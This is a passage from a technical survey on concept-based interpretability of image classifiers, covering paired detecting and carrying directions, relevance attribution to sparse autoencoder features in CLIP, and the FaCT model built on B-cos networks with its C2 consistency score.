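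An ablation partly supports the assumption behind this step, that a network should be unsure of the class when every concept is ambiguous. On EfficientNet, when training used neither the step nor the perpendicularity term, 93 of 1,120 carrying directions had a statistically significant effect on at least one class. Adding the EDDP-C version of the step raised the number to 426, while adding the EDDP-U version raised it to 107. With the perpendicularity term as well, the numbers rose to 673 and 668 respectively, so much of the gain came from that term. On ResNet18, neither the step nor the term made much difference.

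### Concept contribution maps

With both directions, the method can calculate how much a concept contributes at each position. The derivation applies to networks that average the last convolutional layer over all positions and pass the result to a single linear layer. In such a network, the class's weight vector c plays the part of the context vector and is the same for every image. The contribution of concept i at position p is

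$$\phi_{p,i} = (s_i^\top c)\,(v_{p,i} - v^{b}_{p,i})$$

The amount $v_{p,i}$ is measured from the detector's threshold, so it is negative when the concept is absent. The baseline $v^b_{p,i}$ is the corresponding amount in an artificial version of the image that leaves the network highly uncertain. A concept's absence can therefore support a class if its presence would have counted against that class.

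Averaged over all positions, these contributions explain the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. For a photograph of a baseball field, ResNet18 gave a score of 19.7, and the baseline scored almost zero. The concepts left 0.28, or 1.4 per cent, unexplained. The largest positive contributions included a batter's box, a baseball stadium and the absence of a train.

However, the total is right only after a correction. The detecting directions are not perfectly perpendicular to the other concepts' carrying directions, so the simple formula measures the amounts with some error. Doumanoglou and colleagues therefore add a correction to each concept. In the baseball image, the correction changed the sign of the contribution for at least eight concepts, including sky, wall and pool table. Many of these contributions were small. But "train" is also on that list, so if both mentions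 refer to the same unit, the correction determined the sign of one of the strongest pieces of evidence. So although the sum is nearly complete, each concept's share of it is less certain.

### Synthetic data and five real networks

Doumanoglou and colleagues tested the method on activations they generated from three concepts and two distractors in eight dimensions, so the true directions were known. The concepts' carrying directions were 65 to 78 degrees apart. Each detector matched exactly one concept, and the estimated carrying directions aligned perfectly with the true ones. Without the perpendicularity term, the detectors still found the concepts, but the typical error in the measured amounts rose from 0.06 to 0.31 and the carrying directions became less accurate. The researchers did not run PCA or non-negative factorisation on these data, but argued that neither could succeed because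 the true directions were not perpendicular and had negative components. The test was a best case for the method because the data followed the model it assumes.

For the real networks, they used Broden, a collection of 63,000 images with pixel-level labels for 1,197 concepts, to learn directions in the last convolutional layer. For ResNet-50, they used an extended version that adds actions. They used the labels only afterwards, to name and score each unit. The table compares single channels with the same number of EDDP-U directions. Precision is the share of a unit's detections that show the concept in its name. Average precision summarises this over all thresholds. The CLIP distance measures how much a unit's most confident image crops differ according to CLIP, so lower is better.

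| Network | Precision, channels | Precision, EDDP-U | Average precision, channels | Average precision, EDDP-U | CLIP distance, channels | CLIP distance, EDDP-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 7.02 | 6.66 |
| EfficientNet | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 7.35 | 6.81 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 7.35 | 6.95 |
| VGG-16 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 7.50 | 6.95 |
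| ResNet-50 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 6.97 | 6.29 |

Average precision is the fairer comparison because the new method learns its thresholds, whereas each channel counted as active on its highest 0.5 per cent of values. The learned units were cleaner than channels on all five networks by either measure. Principal components did much worse than both, with an average precision between 0.10 and 0.18.

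The gain was smallest on VGG-16, which provided most of the evidence on polysemantic channels above. Average precision rose by only 0.02, and the learned units covered 86 labelled concepts, compared with 90 for the channels. With slightly fewer units than channels, non-negative factorisation had a precision of 0.62 on this network and EDDP-U had 0.59. The CLIP distance improved clearly, however, so the units may have become more coherent in ways that Broden's labels don't capture.

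The units were cleaner, but single concepts were still spread over several of them. On average, an EDDP-U detector found only 18 to 31 per cent of the patches that showed its concept. On ResNet18, merging EDDP-C detectors with the same name raised this share from 20 to 35 per cent but lowered precision somewhat. Detectors trained with labels found 60 per cent, with slightly higher precision than the unmerged detectors. The layer evidently contains better directions for these concepts than the unsupervised method finds.

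Doumanoglou and colleagues tested whether the two directions in a pair belong together by altering images step by step to make a detector respond more strongly, and recording how the activations moved. On ResNet18 and EfficientNet, the activations moved in a direction within about 45 degrees of the carrying direction in roughly 90 per cent of cases. They tested only pairs whose detectors matched a labelled concept reasonably well.

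### Removing a watermark along the carrying direction

An experiment with images of chess pieces shows more directly why a correction needs both directions. Doumanoglou and colleagues trained a small network to recognise bishops, knights and rooks, after watermarking half of the rook images with the word "rook". On test images without the watermark, the network was 93 per cent accurate. When they added the watermark to every test image, the network classified every piece as a rook and its accuracy fell to 34 per cent.

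With six direction pairs, one detector found the watermark reliably, and its carrying direction closely matched one estimated from labelled images. The researchers then changed the activations only where this detector responded, subtracting enough of the carrying direction to bring the measured amount of watermark down to normal. Accuracy on watermarked images rose to 65 per cent, while accuracy on clean images fell by one point. Subtracting along the detecting direction instead did not improve accuracy, even though that direction could locate the watermark, and neither did subtracting along nine of ten random directions. The correction was incomplete, and the dataset had only 210 images.

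### No more concepts than channels

Doumanoglou and colleagues tested only convolutional networks and never learned more concepts than the layer had channels. They see no technical obstacle to learning more, but exact detecting directions would then no longer exist. If grass adds (1, 1) to the two-channel layer, a detector for cars must output zero for both (1, 2) and (1, 1). The only weights that do this are (0, 0), which also output zero for cars.

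## Attributing predictions to sparse autoencoder features in CLIP

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) use far more directions than a layer has channels. The tradeoff is that feature detection is no longer exactly linear and reconstruction is no longer exact, so part of the activation, and of its relevance, doesn't belong to any feature.

### The limit on perpendicular directions

A layer with D channels can have at most D mutually perpendicular directions. Any D such directions form a basis, and a vector's weight on each is its projection onto it. A vector perpendicular to all of them would have zero weight on each, so it would be the zero vector, which has no direction.

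There are far more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones, especially when D is large. Their overlaps do little harm if the concepts they represent rarely appear together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes small networks that had to store more features than they had neurons. When each feature was present at least half of the time, every neuron represented a single feature. When features were present 20 to 50 per cent of the time, the three most important features each had their own neuron, but two other neurons shared the encoding of three more features.

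### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation vector x into feature strengths, and a decoder, which turns the strengths back into an approximation of x:

$$x = \sum_i a_i v_i + b + \varepsilon$$

Here $a_i$ is the strength of feature i, $v_i$ is its direction, b is a constant offset (the bias), and ε is the reconstruction error. Training makes ε small over many activation vectors and leaves the network under study unchanged. Doumanoglou and colleagues relate the encoder to their detecting directions and the decoder to their carrying directions.

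Unlike their method, an SAE must also keep most strengths at zero. Some versions penalize the total strength. Others use a top-k rule. As *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) describes it, the encoder scores every feature, keeps the k largest positive scores as strengths and sets the rest to zero.

The top-k rule can separate cars, scales and grass in the two-channel layer. Suppose the encoder scores each concept by projecting the activation onto its direction, scaled to length 1, and keeps only the highest score (k = 1):

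| Image shows | Activation | Score, car | Score, scales | Score, grass | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a car | (2, 1) | 2.24 | 1.79 | 2.12 | car |
| scales | (1, 2) | 1.79 | 2.24 | 2.12 | scales |
| grass | (1, 1) | 1.34 | 1.34 | 1.41 | grass |
| a car and scales | (3, 3) | 4.02 | 4.02 | 4.24 | grass |

A car raises the grass score almost as much as the car score, but the selection step discards grass. The method identifies each concept correctly and reconstructs it exactly when no other concept is present. When a car and scales appear together, it identifies them as grass. The reconstruction is still exact, so a low reconstruction error would not reveal the mistake. The method relies on the assumption that few concepts are present at once.

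### CLIP is not a convolutional network

The most direct application of relevance to SAE features uses a version of CLIP that is a vision transformer, not a convolutional network. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that an image and its caption receive similar vectors, called embeddings. To classify an image, CLIP is given the class names as text, and the class whose embedding is closest to the image's is chosen.

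A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each patch by a vector, called a token. It also adds a class token, which has no position in the image. In each block of the network, self-attention lets every token draw on all the others. The network has no filters or feature maps. The coordinates of a token's vector take the place of channels, and the same limit on the number of perpendicular directions applies to them.

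After the last block, CLIP normalises the class token and projects it to the image embedding e. The output for a text with embedding t is the cosine similarity $y = \cos(e, t)$.

In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained top-k autoencoders on the class token of the last block, using ImageNet images. Each autoencoder had 30,000 features, of which at most 64 could be active for any image. In ViT-L/14, the version they used for their main tests, the class token has 1,024 coordinates, so the autoencoder has about 29 features per coordinate.

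### Relevance through the decoder

The decoder only multiplies and adds, so relevance passes through it as it does through a virtual layer. With the context vector c, the shares of feature i, the bias and the error are

$$R_i = a_i\,(v_i^\top c), \qquad R_b = b^\top c, \qquad R_\varepsilon = \varepsilon^\top c$$

The shares of the features, the bias and the error add up to $x^\top c$, the total for the layer. Conservation therefore holds only if the bias and the error keep their shares.

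In the earlier example with wheels and feathers, the activation (4, 3) and the context vector (2, 1) gave a score of 11. Suppose an autoencoder with no bias represents this activation with a single feature along the wheel direction (0.8, 0.6) with a strength of 4.5. The reconstruction is (3.6, 2.7) and the error is (0.4, 0.3).

| Part | Vector | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel feature | (3.6, 2.7) | 9.9 |
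| Reconstruction error | (0.4, 0.3) | 1.1 |
| Total | (4, 3) | 11 |

### What is lost without the error's share

An explanation that lists only features would show 9.9 here, without indicating that a tenth of the score is missing. If it also rescaled the scores to add up to 100 per cent, the wheels would appear to explain everything. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) defines concept scores by passing only the reconstruction to the rest of the network, which has a similar effect. In the example, the network would output 9.9 instead of the original score, and the feature would account for all of it.

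The missing relevance may belong to a concept already on the list. The true strength along the wheel direction is 5, so the missing 1.1 belongs to the wheel concept, whose strength the autoencoder underestimated. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls this feature shrinking and shows that it can change how features rank by strength. In one of its examples, features with true strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 are estimated at 0.2 and 0, while a third keeps its strength of 0.5 and becomes the strongest.

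The error can also hide a different concept. In the same example, the activation (1, 7) contained both wheels and feathers. If the dictionary has no feature for feathers, the wheel feature receives an attribution of 11 and the error receives −2, the only evidence against the class.

Researchers normally report reconstruction error as a share of variance. Because variance is a squared quantity, this share can differ from the share of relevance that is missing. The error (0.4, 0.3) has 1 per cent of the activation's squared length but 10 per cent of the relevance. Reported values also vary widely. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) left only 0.2 per cent of the variance unexplained in an aircraft classifier. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examined a language model in which the unexplained share ranged from 6 to 53 per cent depending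 on the layer, and kept the error as a separate term in the analysis.

A larger dictionary may not solve the problem. According to *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), part of the error stays constant as autoencoders grow, if the number of active features stays the same. Much of the error is also predictable from the activations, so it isn't just noise. (A more drastic option is to build the autoencoder into the model, so that the prediction itself uses the reconstruction.)

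### Scoring features for a text

Dreyer and colleagues score each feature by multiplying its strength by the gradient of the output:

$$R_i = a_i \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i}$$

This attribution estimates how much the similarity to the text would fall if the feature were set to zero. It is the decoder formula above, with the gradient as the context vector. The derivation also includes the bias and the error as components, but the tests rank only the features.

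They compare this score with the Logit Lens, a technique from research on language models. It sends a feature's direction through the last steps of the network on its own and measures how similar the result, $\tilde v_i$, is to the text. This value is the same for every image. If the normalisation step's own bias is negligible, the two scores are related by

$$R_i = a_i\, s_i\, \big(\cos(\tilde v_i, t) - y \cos(\tilde v_i, e)\big)$$

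where $s_i$ is a positive scaling factor. The first term in the brackets is the Logit Lens. The second is a correction that depends on the image. Suppose the output is 0.3 and a feature has a similarity of 0.2 to the text and 0.8 to the image embedding. The bracket is then 0.2 − 0.24, which is negative. The feature matches the text to some extent, but less than the rest of the image does, so strengthening it would lower the output.

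These scores, together with those of the bias and the error, sum to zero rather than to the output, because cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors and doubling the activation does not change it. In a simplified version without the normalisation and projection, if the text embedding points along (1, 0), the activation (4, 3) has a similarity of 0.8. The gradient is (0.072, −0.096), so the two channels receive scores of 0.288 and −0.288. A feature's score in CLIP is therefore not a percentage of the similarity, as it would be if the scores added up to it.

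In the same example, setting the first channel to zero would lower the similarity by 0.8, almost three times the gradient estimate. With up to 64 active features, removing one usually changes the angle much less, so the estimate should be closer.

### Deletion and insertion tests

To test the scores, Dreyer and colleagues used 50 images from each of 100 ImageNet classes, with the class name as the text. In the deletion test, they set the ten highest-ranked features to zero one after another and recorded how quickly the similarity between image and text fell. In the insertion test, they started with all features at zero and restored them in order of rank.

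Strength times gradient did well in both the deletion and insertion tests, and clearly outperformed the Logit Lens, which ignores how strongly a feature is active. Multiplying the Logit Lens by the feature's strength made it about as good as strength times gradient for deletion, but often not for insertion, where the correction term seems to matter more. Integrated Gradients was generally better when many features were deleted, but it took roughly ten times as much computation.

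Ranking features by activation strength alone worked poorly. In the two largest models, the most active feature sometimes contributed nothing to the similarity or reduced it. The Logit Lens did best only when the researchers ranked features once for all images, using scores averaged over random images instead of images of the class. These results support the ranking for individual images, but the tests compare orderings, so they do not measure how much of the output the features explain together.

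### Are relevant features easier to interpret?

Dreyer and colleagues report that highly relevant features tend to be easier to interpret than weak ones. They measured clarity, the visual similarity of the images that activate a feature most, for the 17,455 features in ViT-L/14 that were active often enough. Most had unexpectedly low clarity, but clarity correlated with the feature's strength on those images (correlation 0.75).

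However, the correlation concerns activation, which the deletion tests showed is a poor guide to relevance, so the evidence is indirect. It is still useful to someone reading an explanation, because a strongly active feature is more likely to have a recognisable meaning. Features that were active on more images also tended to be clearer, contrary to the common assumption that rarer activation makes a feature more interpretable.

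The features received 5,363 different concept labels, compared with fewer than 500 for the principal components. Part of this difference comes from the number of units, since there can be at most 1,024 principal components. A second CLIP model labeled each unit with the best match from a list of class names, but a best match does not show that a feature responds to only one concept.

### Ambiguous words, lettering and artefacts

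The features showed that CLIP relies on several things its users might not expect. Some strongly active features did not closely match any of the roughly 21,000 class names in the larger ImageNet vocabulary. They responded to clip art, scenes from computer games, watermarks or car logos.

To find mistakes systematically, the researchers calculated the normal range of each feature's relevance for images of a class. They then looked for images from other classes that also scored highly for that class name, and flagged features whose relevance was more than three standard deviations above the class average. After checking the results by hand, they counted 232 cases:

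| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous word | 76 | "crane" matches both the bird and the machine |
| Compound noun | 78 | "Egyptian cat" |
| Lettering in the image | 21 | written text that resembles the class name |
| Spurious correlation | 57 | an object or background that often accompanies the class |

The word "crane" is ambiguous, but a feature that responds only to construction machines is not, and it can correctly receive relevance for the word. A channel that responded to both machines and birds would have hidden the ambiguity, because its score would look normal for either meaning.

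The distinction also helps with choosing a remedy. Longer class descriptions raised the AUROC for telling true images from misleading ones by 0.135 for ambiguous words and 0.060 for compound nouns, but made no measurable difference for spurious correlations. Linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image embeddings handled ambiguous words and lettering better but were more vulnerable to spurious correlations.

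### The red skin lesions

In a medical case study, Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish melanoma from other lesions, using embeddings from a version of CLIP adapted to skin lesions. Two of the most influential features responded to red or pink tones, with mean relevances of 4.9 and 2.8 per cent. The classifier treated redness as evidence against melanoma.

The researchers confirmed this by doubling the red values in the images, which lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5 to 59.9 per cent and raised accuracy on other lesions from 68.1 to 82.8 per cent. They then used feature 2703 to sort the other lesions into very red and less red images. The difference between the two groups' average embeddings gave a direction for redness, much like the carrying directions of Pahde and colleagues. Adding random amounts of this direction during training made the classifier less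 sensitive to it. Doubling the red values now lowered accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 points instead of 20.6.

This is good evidence that the scores can find a cue that affects predictions, but weaker evidence about what the feature represents. The researchers describe the cue as a red background, but doubling the red values also changes the lesion. After retraining, feature 2703 counted as evidence for melanoma, which they consider valid if the feature refers to the lesion itself. If it responds to both the lesion and the background, it combines a medical sign with an artefact.

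### From a feature to the pixels

A reader also needs to know which part of the image activated a feature. In a convolutional network, a channel's activation map shows this roughly. In a transformer, self-attention can bring in information from anywhere in the image, so a feature may be active at one patch because of what is in another. Features of the class token have no position in the image.

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, used autoencoders trained on each layer of CLIP ViT-L/14 to trace a feature's activation back to image patches. They propagated relevance from the activation through the autoencoder's encoder and the transformer, using a version of LRP adapted to attention. A feature they named "despair" was most active on a patch of background floor, but they traced this activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture.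 The feature responded only when there was also a frowning face.

To compare the two kinds of map, the researchers started with a blank image and inserted patches in order of importance. Patches ranked by relevance restored the feature's activation much faster than patches ranked by the activation map. LRP also did better than Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and an approximation of Shapley values. Ranking by relevance gave a modest gain even for features whose activation maps looked sensible.

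Han and colleagues inspected 100 features per layer to estimate how often the activation map misleads. Features with misleading maps were rare before layer 9 and reached about 14 per cent in layer 22. The judgement was subjective and the sample small, but the increase fits the idea that attention gradually mixes information from the whole image. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) has since proposed a score for how much a CLIP feature depends on context.

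Activation maps may also be scattered for reasons other than attention. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) attributes fragmented features partly to training, because an ordinary autoencoder treats each patch independently of its neighbours. A version that took neighbouring patches into account learned features that matched concepts better. Relevance maps can show what triggers each fragment of a feature fragmented by training, but they cannot repair the feature.

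A map that starts from a feature's activation shows what the feature detects, while a CRP heatmap starts from the class score and shows which of that evidence contributes to a particular output. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026), which applies CRP to genetic sequences, uses both kinds. Han and colleagues tested only detection. Explaining a CLIP prediction down to the pixels would also require tracing the output back to the feature, as Dreyer and colleagues do.

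Linking features in several layers is less reliable. In language models, Li found that setting one feature to zero changed which features the next layer's top-k autoencoder selected in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. Gradients miss these changes because they are computed with the selection held fixed. When Li corrected for this, predictions of feature strength became much more accurate, but predictions of the effect on the model's output became less accurate. These abrupt changes in selection evidently exaggerate what happens in the model itself.

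### How much exists for convolutional networks

Little of this work has been done for convolutional networks. No published study appears to propagate LRP relevance through a large sparse dictionary in a convolutional classifier, and *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* still treats each filter as one concept. There is no technical obstacle, because the decoder formula applies at each position $p$. A feature's score for the whole image would be $\sum_p a_i(p)\, v_i^\top c(p)$, with similar sums for the bias and the error.

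The closest precedent, *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations* (Qi, Khorram and Li, 2017), predates the current interest in SAEs. It attached a small autoencoder to a late layer of a convolutional network and traced each autoencoder unit back to the pixels with excitation backpropagation, a method related to LRP. For a European goldfinch, the two main units highlighted golden feathers and a red forehead. But the autoencoder compressed the layer into a few units instead of expanding it, and "sparse" meant that it reproduced only some of the layer's values. The attribution scores also explained a simple model trained to imitate the network's output rather than the network itself.

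*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* includes SAEs in its general formula and shows concepts that an SAE found in ResNet-50, but its measurements use other dictionaries. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which it recommends, had a relative reconstruction error of 0.57 on ResNet-50, so leaving out the error's contribution to the prediction could matter a great deal.

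*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui et al., 2026) reverses the order of the steps. It uses Integrated Gradients to calculate how much each channel of ResNet-50 contributes to the highest class score, then trains an SAE on these contributions. The resulting patterns of channels matched ImageNet classes better than patterns learned from activations, and better identified which channels to remove to disable a class. But a pattern that matches a class may contain several concepts, as a PRCA direction can. The method also sums each channel's contributions over the image before passing them to the SAE, so evidence for and against the class may already have cancelled out.

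Other studies train SAEs on convolutional networks without calculating relevance. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, split some polysemantic neurons in early layers into purer features and found curve detectors that had not been visible in any single neuron. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, extended the approach to later layers.

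Sharma comes closest to measuring the effect of the reconstruction error. The aircraft classifier was a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and the autoencoder had 8,192 features for 768 channels. Sharma set features to zero and compared the result with a run that only encoded and decoded the activations, which separates a feature's effect from the reconstruction error's. Sharma tested eight features, chosen partly because they looked interpretable. Even so, one of them responded to a landing-gear strut and to various parts of the fuselage and engines, all on the same type of aircraft.

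## Building the sparse autoencoder into the classifier

An explanation has to assign part of the score to the reconstruction error only if the classifier keeps using the original activations. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) makes the classifier predict from the reconstruction instead, so the error no longer affects the output. In the earlier wheel example, the model's actual score would be 9.9 instead of 11.

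The FaCT model (short for "faithful concept traces") combines an autoencoder with a network made of B-cos layers. These layers make it possible to divide a score exactly among the units below.

### Layers with input-dependent weights

A B-cos unit, which *B-cos Networks* (2022) introduced, scales its weights to length 1 and multiplies the usual weighted sum by a power of the cosine of the angle between the weights and the input:

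$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \hat w^\top x \; |\cos(x, \hat w)|^{B-1}$$

With B = 1 the unit is linear. With a larger B, its output shrinks as the angle between the input and the weights grows. Suppose the weights are the wheel direction (0.8, 0.6) and B = 2. The activations (4, 3) and (1, 7) both contain 5 units of that direction, so a linear unit would output 5 for each. The B-cos unit outputs 5 for (4, 3), which points along the weights, but only 3.54 for (1, 7), which is 45 degrees away.

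For a given input, the cosine is a fixed number, and multiplying the weights by it gives the effective weights. For (1, 7) they are (0.57, 0.42), so the two channels contribute 0.57 and 2.97, which add up to 3.54. Each layer of a B-cos network multiplies its input by a matrix of effective weights in this way, so the whole network multiplies the image by the product of these matrices:

$$f(x) = \tilde W_L \cdots \tilde W_2 \tilde W_1 \, x = W(x)\, x$$

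The matrix W(x) changes from image to image, but applying it to its own image reproduces the output exactly. Multiplying each pixel value by its effective weight gives that pixel's contribution to the output.

ReLU networks without biases allow the same rewriting, but according to *B-cos GNNs* (2026), their effective weights are hard to interpret because they do not generally align with the input. Training a B-cos network encourages this alignment. A B-cos unit reaches its maximum output only when its weights point in the same direction as its input, so rewarding a high score for the correct class pushes the weights towards patterns typical of that class.

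Biases would break the exact sum, just as they can break conservation in LRP. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, found that biases accounted for most of the gap between the two highest-scoring classes in some small networks, so they removed biases from the convolutional and normalisation layers. With standard training, the B-cos version of ResNet-50 was 75.9 per cent accurate on ImageNet, 0.2 points below the ordinary version, and the B-cos version of DenseNet-121 was 73.6 per cent accurate, 0.8 points below. A longer training procedure raised the B-cos ResNet-50's accuracy but widened the gap with the ordinary version to 1.4 points.

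Vision transformers are a partial exception because they add a position code to each patch, which affects the output but is not part of the image. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues use a B-cos transformer from the same collection of models, so that transformer's pixel contributions are probably incomplete.

Even when the contributions sum exactly to the output, they do not show how the output would change if a concept were absent. The activation (1, 7) also contains 5 units of feathers along (−0.6, 0.8), which is perpendicular to the unit's weights, so feathers contribute zero. But removing them would change the activation to (4, 3) and raise the output from 3.54 to 5. Feathers lower the output by changing the cosine, which the sum treats as fixed.

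### An autoencoder without biases

FaCT starts with a B-cos network already trained on ImageNet and keeps its weights fixed. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues train a top-k autoencoder to reconstruct the activation vectors of one layer, then insert it into the network. For the last block of ResNet-50, the autoencoder has 16,384 features for 2,048 channels, and at most 16 features are active at each position. The training data include more vectors from positions that contributed strongly to a prediction, so the reconstruction should be most accurate where errors would most affect the prediction.

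The encoder and decoder have no biases. An encoder bias would add an amount to a feature's activation that couldn't be attributed to any pixel, and a decoder bias would add an amount to the score that couldn't be attributed to any feature. The encoder's ReLU and the top-k selection don't cause this problem, because for a given input they only multiply each value by 1 or 0.

The score for a class is then an exact sum over features k and positions p:

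$$y = \sum_k \Big( \sum_p a_k(p)\, v_k^\top c(p) \Big)$$

This is the decoder formula applied at every position, without the bias and error terms. The context vector $c(p)$ consists of the effective weights that connect position $p$ to the class.

A feature's total activation is likewise an exact sum over the values $x_i$ of the image's pixels, with effective weights $w_{k,i}(x)$:

$$\sum_p a_k(p) = \sum_i w_{k,i}(x)\, x_i$$

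This sum gives each feature a heatmap of the pixels that activated it. A second heatmap gives more weight to positions that matter for a class, so it shows the pixels behind the feature's contribution to that class. The researchers derived both but saw no clear difference between them, so they show only the first.

With autoencoders in two layers, the same arithmetic shows how much an earlier feature contributes to a later one. In one example, a feature for curves supplies 2.9 per cent of the activation of a later feature for wheels. All classes share the same features. Some are specific, such as one for fox heads that is active for only two classes, while others, such as animal eyes, appear across many species.

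These sums would be exact for any dictionary, even one full of polysemantic features. The researchers also compared the directions in dictionaries that allowed 8, 16 or 32 active features per position, using a stability score on which 1 means a perfect match. The scores were 0.76 for an early layer of DenseNet-121 and 0.70 for a late one, so different dictionaries produce somewhat different lists of concepts.

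### The C2 score

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues propose a concept-consistency score, C2, to measure whether each feature represents one concept. It uses DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, to compare the image regions that activate a feature. Human annotations are less suitable because they often omit concepts the network uses, such as a ship's mast, or divide objects into different parts than the network does.

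1. DINOv2 computes a feature vector for each part of an image. A second model, LoftUp, refines these into one vector per pixel, and the researchers subtract the average vector of the dataset.
2. The concept's heatmap, scaled to add up to 1, serves as a set of weights for averaging these vectors. The result, $e_k(I)$, describes what activated concept k in image I.
3. The consistency of the concept is the similarity of these descriptions across pairs of images, weighted by the concept's share of activation in each image, $s_k(I)$:

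$$\text{Consistency}_k = \sum_{I \neq J} s_k(I)\, s_k(J)\, \cos\big(e_k(I), e_k(J)\big)$$

4. C2 is the average consistency of all concepts minus that of a random concept, which has an arbitrary heatmap on every image.

Subtracting the random baseline keeps class-specific methods such as CRAFT from gaining a large unfair advantage. Two photographs of the same class look alike whichever regions the heatmap highlights, so a random concept had an average consistency of 0.40 within a single class, compared with 0.0005 across all of ImageNet.

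For the comparison with channels, both kinds of unit came from the same type of B-cos network:

| Network and layer | C2, channels | C2, FaCT concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, block 4/4 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| DenseNet-121, block 3/4 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-34 trained on birds, block 3/4 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-34 trained on birds, block 4/4 | 0.32 | 0.58 |

Inserting the autoencoder reduced accuracy by less than 3 per cent on ImageNet and by less than 1 per cent for these two layers of the bird classifier. FaCT's concepts also scored higher than those of CRAFT and CRP, but that comparison is less controlled because the two older methods used ordinary networks and other kinds of heatmap.

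The gain over channels is large, but a score of 0.37 does not mean that a typical feature is monosemantic. A polysemantic feature might respond to cars in half of its images and reptile scales in the other half. If DINOv2 embeddings have a similarity of 1 within each group and 0 between the groups, about half of all pairs score 1, and the feature's consistency is close to 0.5. A feature for one loosely defined concept could easily score lower. C2 also uses only the 5 per cent of images that activate a concept most (or ten images, if that is more), so it can miss a second concept that activates the feature weakly.

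*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) has since used C2 to evaluate small sets of autoencoder features chosen for a particular task. Sets of about 145 features chosen to match a classifier's output had an average consistency of 0.36 across six datasets, compared with 0.27 for larger sets chosen at random. An average for a whole dictionary can therefore hide considerable differences between features. This work comes from the same institute as FaCT, so it is not an independent test of the score. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) advises against relying on any single score, because the established measures it compared did not correlate with one another.

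### The user study

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues asked 38 volunteers to judge, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether sets of images corresponded to a single, understandable concept. The study used 200 randomly chosen FaCT concepts and 60 channels from a B-cos DenseNet-121, half from an early layer and half from a late one. Each question showed the ten images that most activated one concept or channel. The channels always came with heatmaps, while the concepts appeared both with and without them. The researchers divided the resulting 460 questions among ten groups of participants so that nobody saw the same concept in both versions.

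Participants rated the concepts as much more interpretable than the channels in both layers. For the late layer, all 38 participants' ratings correlated positively with the consistency scores, and the correlation was above 0.7 for 20 of them. This supports C2 as a measure of how coherent a unit's top images look to people. But like the score, the ratings can miss polysemantic units, since such a unit would be rated highly if its ten strongest images all showed the same thing.

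Heatmaps raised the ratings of early concepts by about half a point on average. People could recognise some patterns, such as upward curves, only with a heatmap. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because the detailed comparison covers concepts that averaged 2.5 or less without heatmaps. Each average came from only about four people, so some of these concepts probably got low ratings by chance and would have scored higher with a second group even without heatmaps.

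### Deleting concepts

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues evaluated the contributions with a deletion test like the one for CLIP, using 400 images from 50 classes. They recorded accuracy as well as the class score. Deleting concepts in order of contribution reduced both measures faster than deleting them in order of saliency, which uses gradients, or in order of the Sobol indices from CRAFT. The advantage was greatest in early layers.

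Contributions ranked the concepts better than these two alternatives, even though a concept's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. The comparison with Sobol indices is somewhat unfair because Sobol indices require more runs of the network as the dictionary grows. The researchers used an eighth of CRAFT's sampling effort and still needed more than 32,000 runs per image. They did not compare contributions with strength times gradient, which did well in the CLIP tests.

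### Concepts that are always active

In block 2/4 of DenseNet-121, accuracy collapsed when the researchers deleted only a few concepts. They traced this to a small set of concepts that were active on every image and contributed to every decision. They suspect that these concepts represent the average activation vector. An ordinary autoencoder can store that average in its decoder bias, but FaCT has no bias, so its concepts have to store it instead. When the researchers protected these concepts from deletion, accuracy no longer collapsed, and ranking by contribution still worked best.

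A concept that is active on every image cannot represent something that only some images show. If the suspicion is right, part of each exact sum is a constant that the method lists as a concept. The sum then accounts for the whole score, but part of it doesn't correspond to anything a person could find in the picture. Someone who reads that yellow contributes 4.3 per cent to the score for "school bus" also needs to know how much the always-active concepts contribute.

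B-cos networks can develop a similar substitute for biases on their own. Böhle and colleagues found that some of their networks used the edges of the image, which are always present, to raise the scores of all classes, so the edges dominated the heatmaps. Subtracting the average contribution across classes removed the edges and left heatmaps focused on the object. The same subtraction should work for FaCT, because all classes share its features. It would cancel whatever an always-active concept adds equally to every score, but not any part that favours some classes over others.

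### A basketball picture classified as volleyball

The shared features are useful for examining mistakes. In one example, a FaCT model based on DenseNet-121 classified a picture of basketball as volleyball. Ordinary B-cos heatmaps for the two classes did not clearly show why, so the researchers calculated each concept's contribution to both scores and looked at the twelve largest contributions to each.

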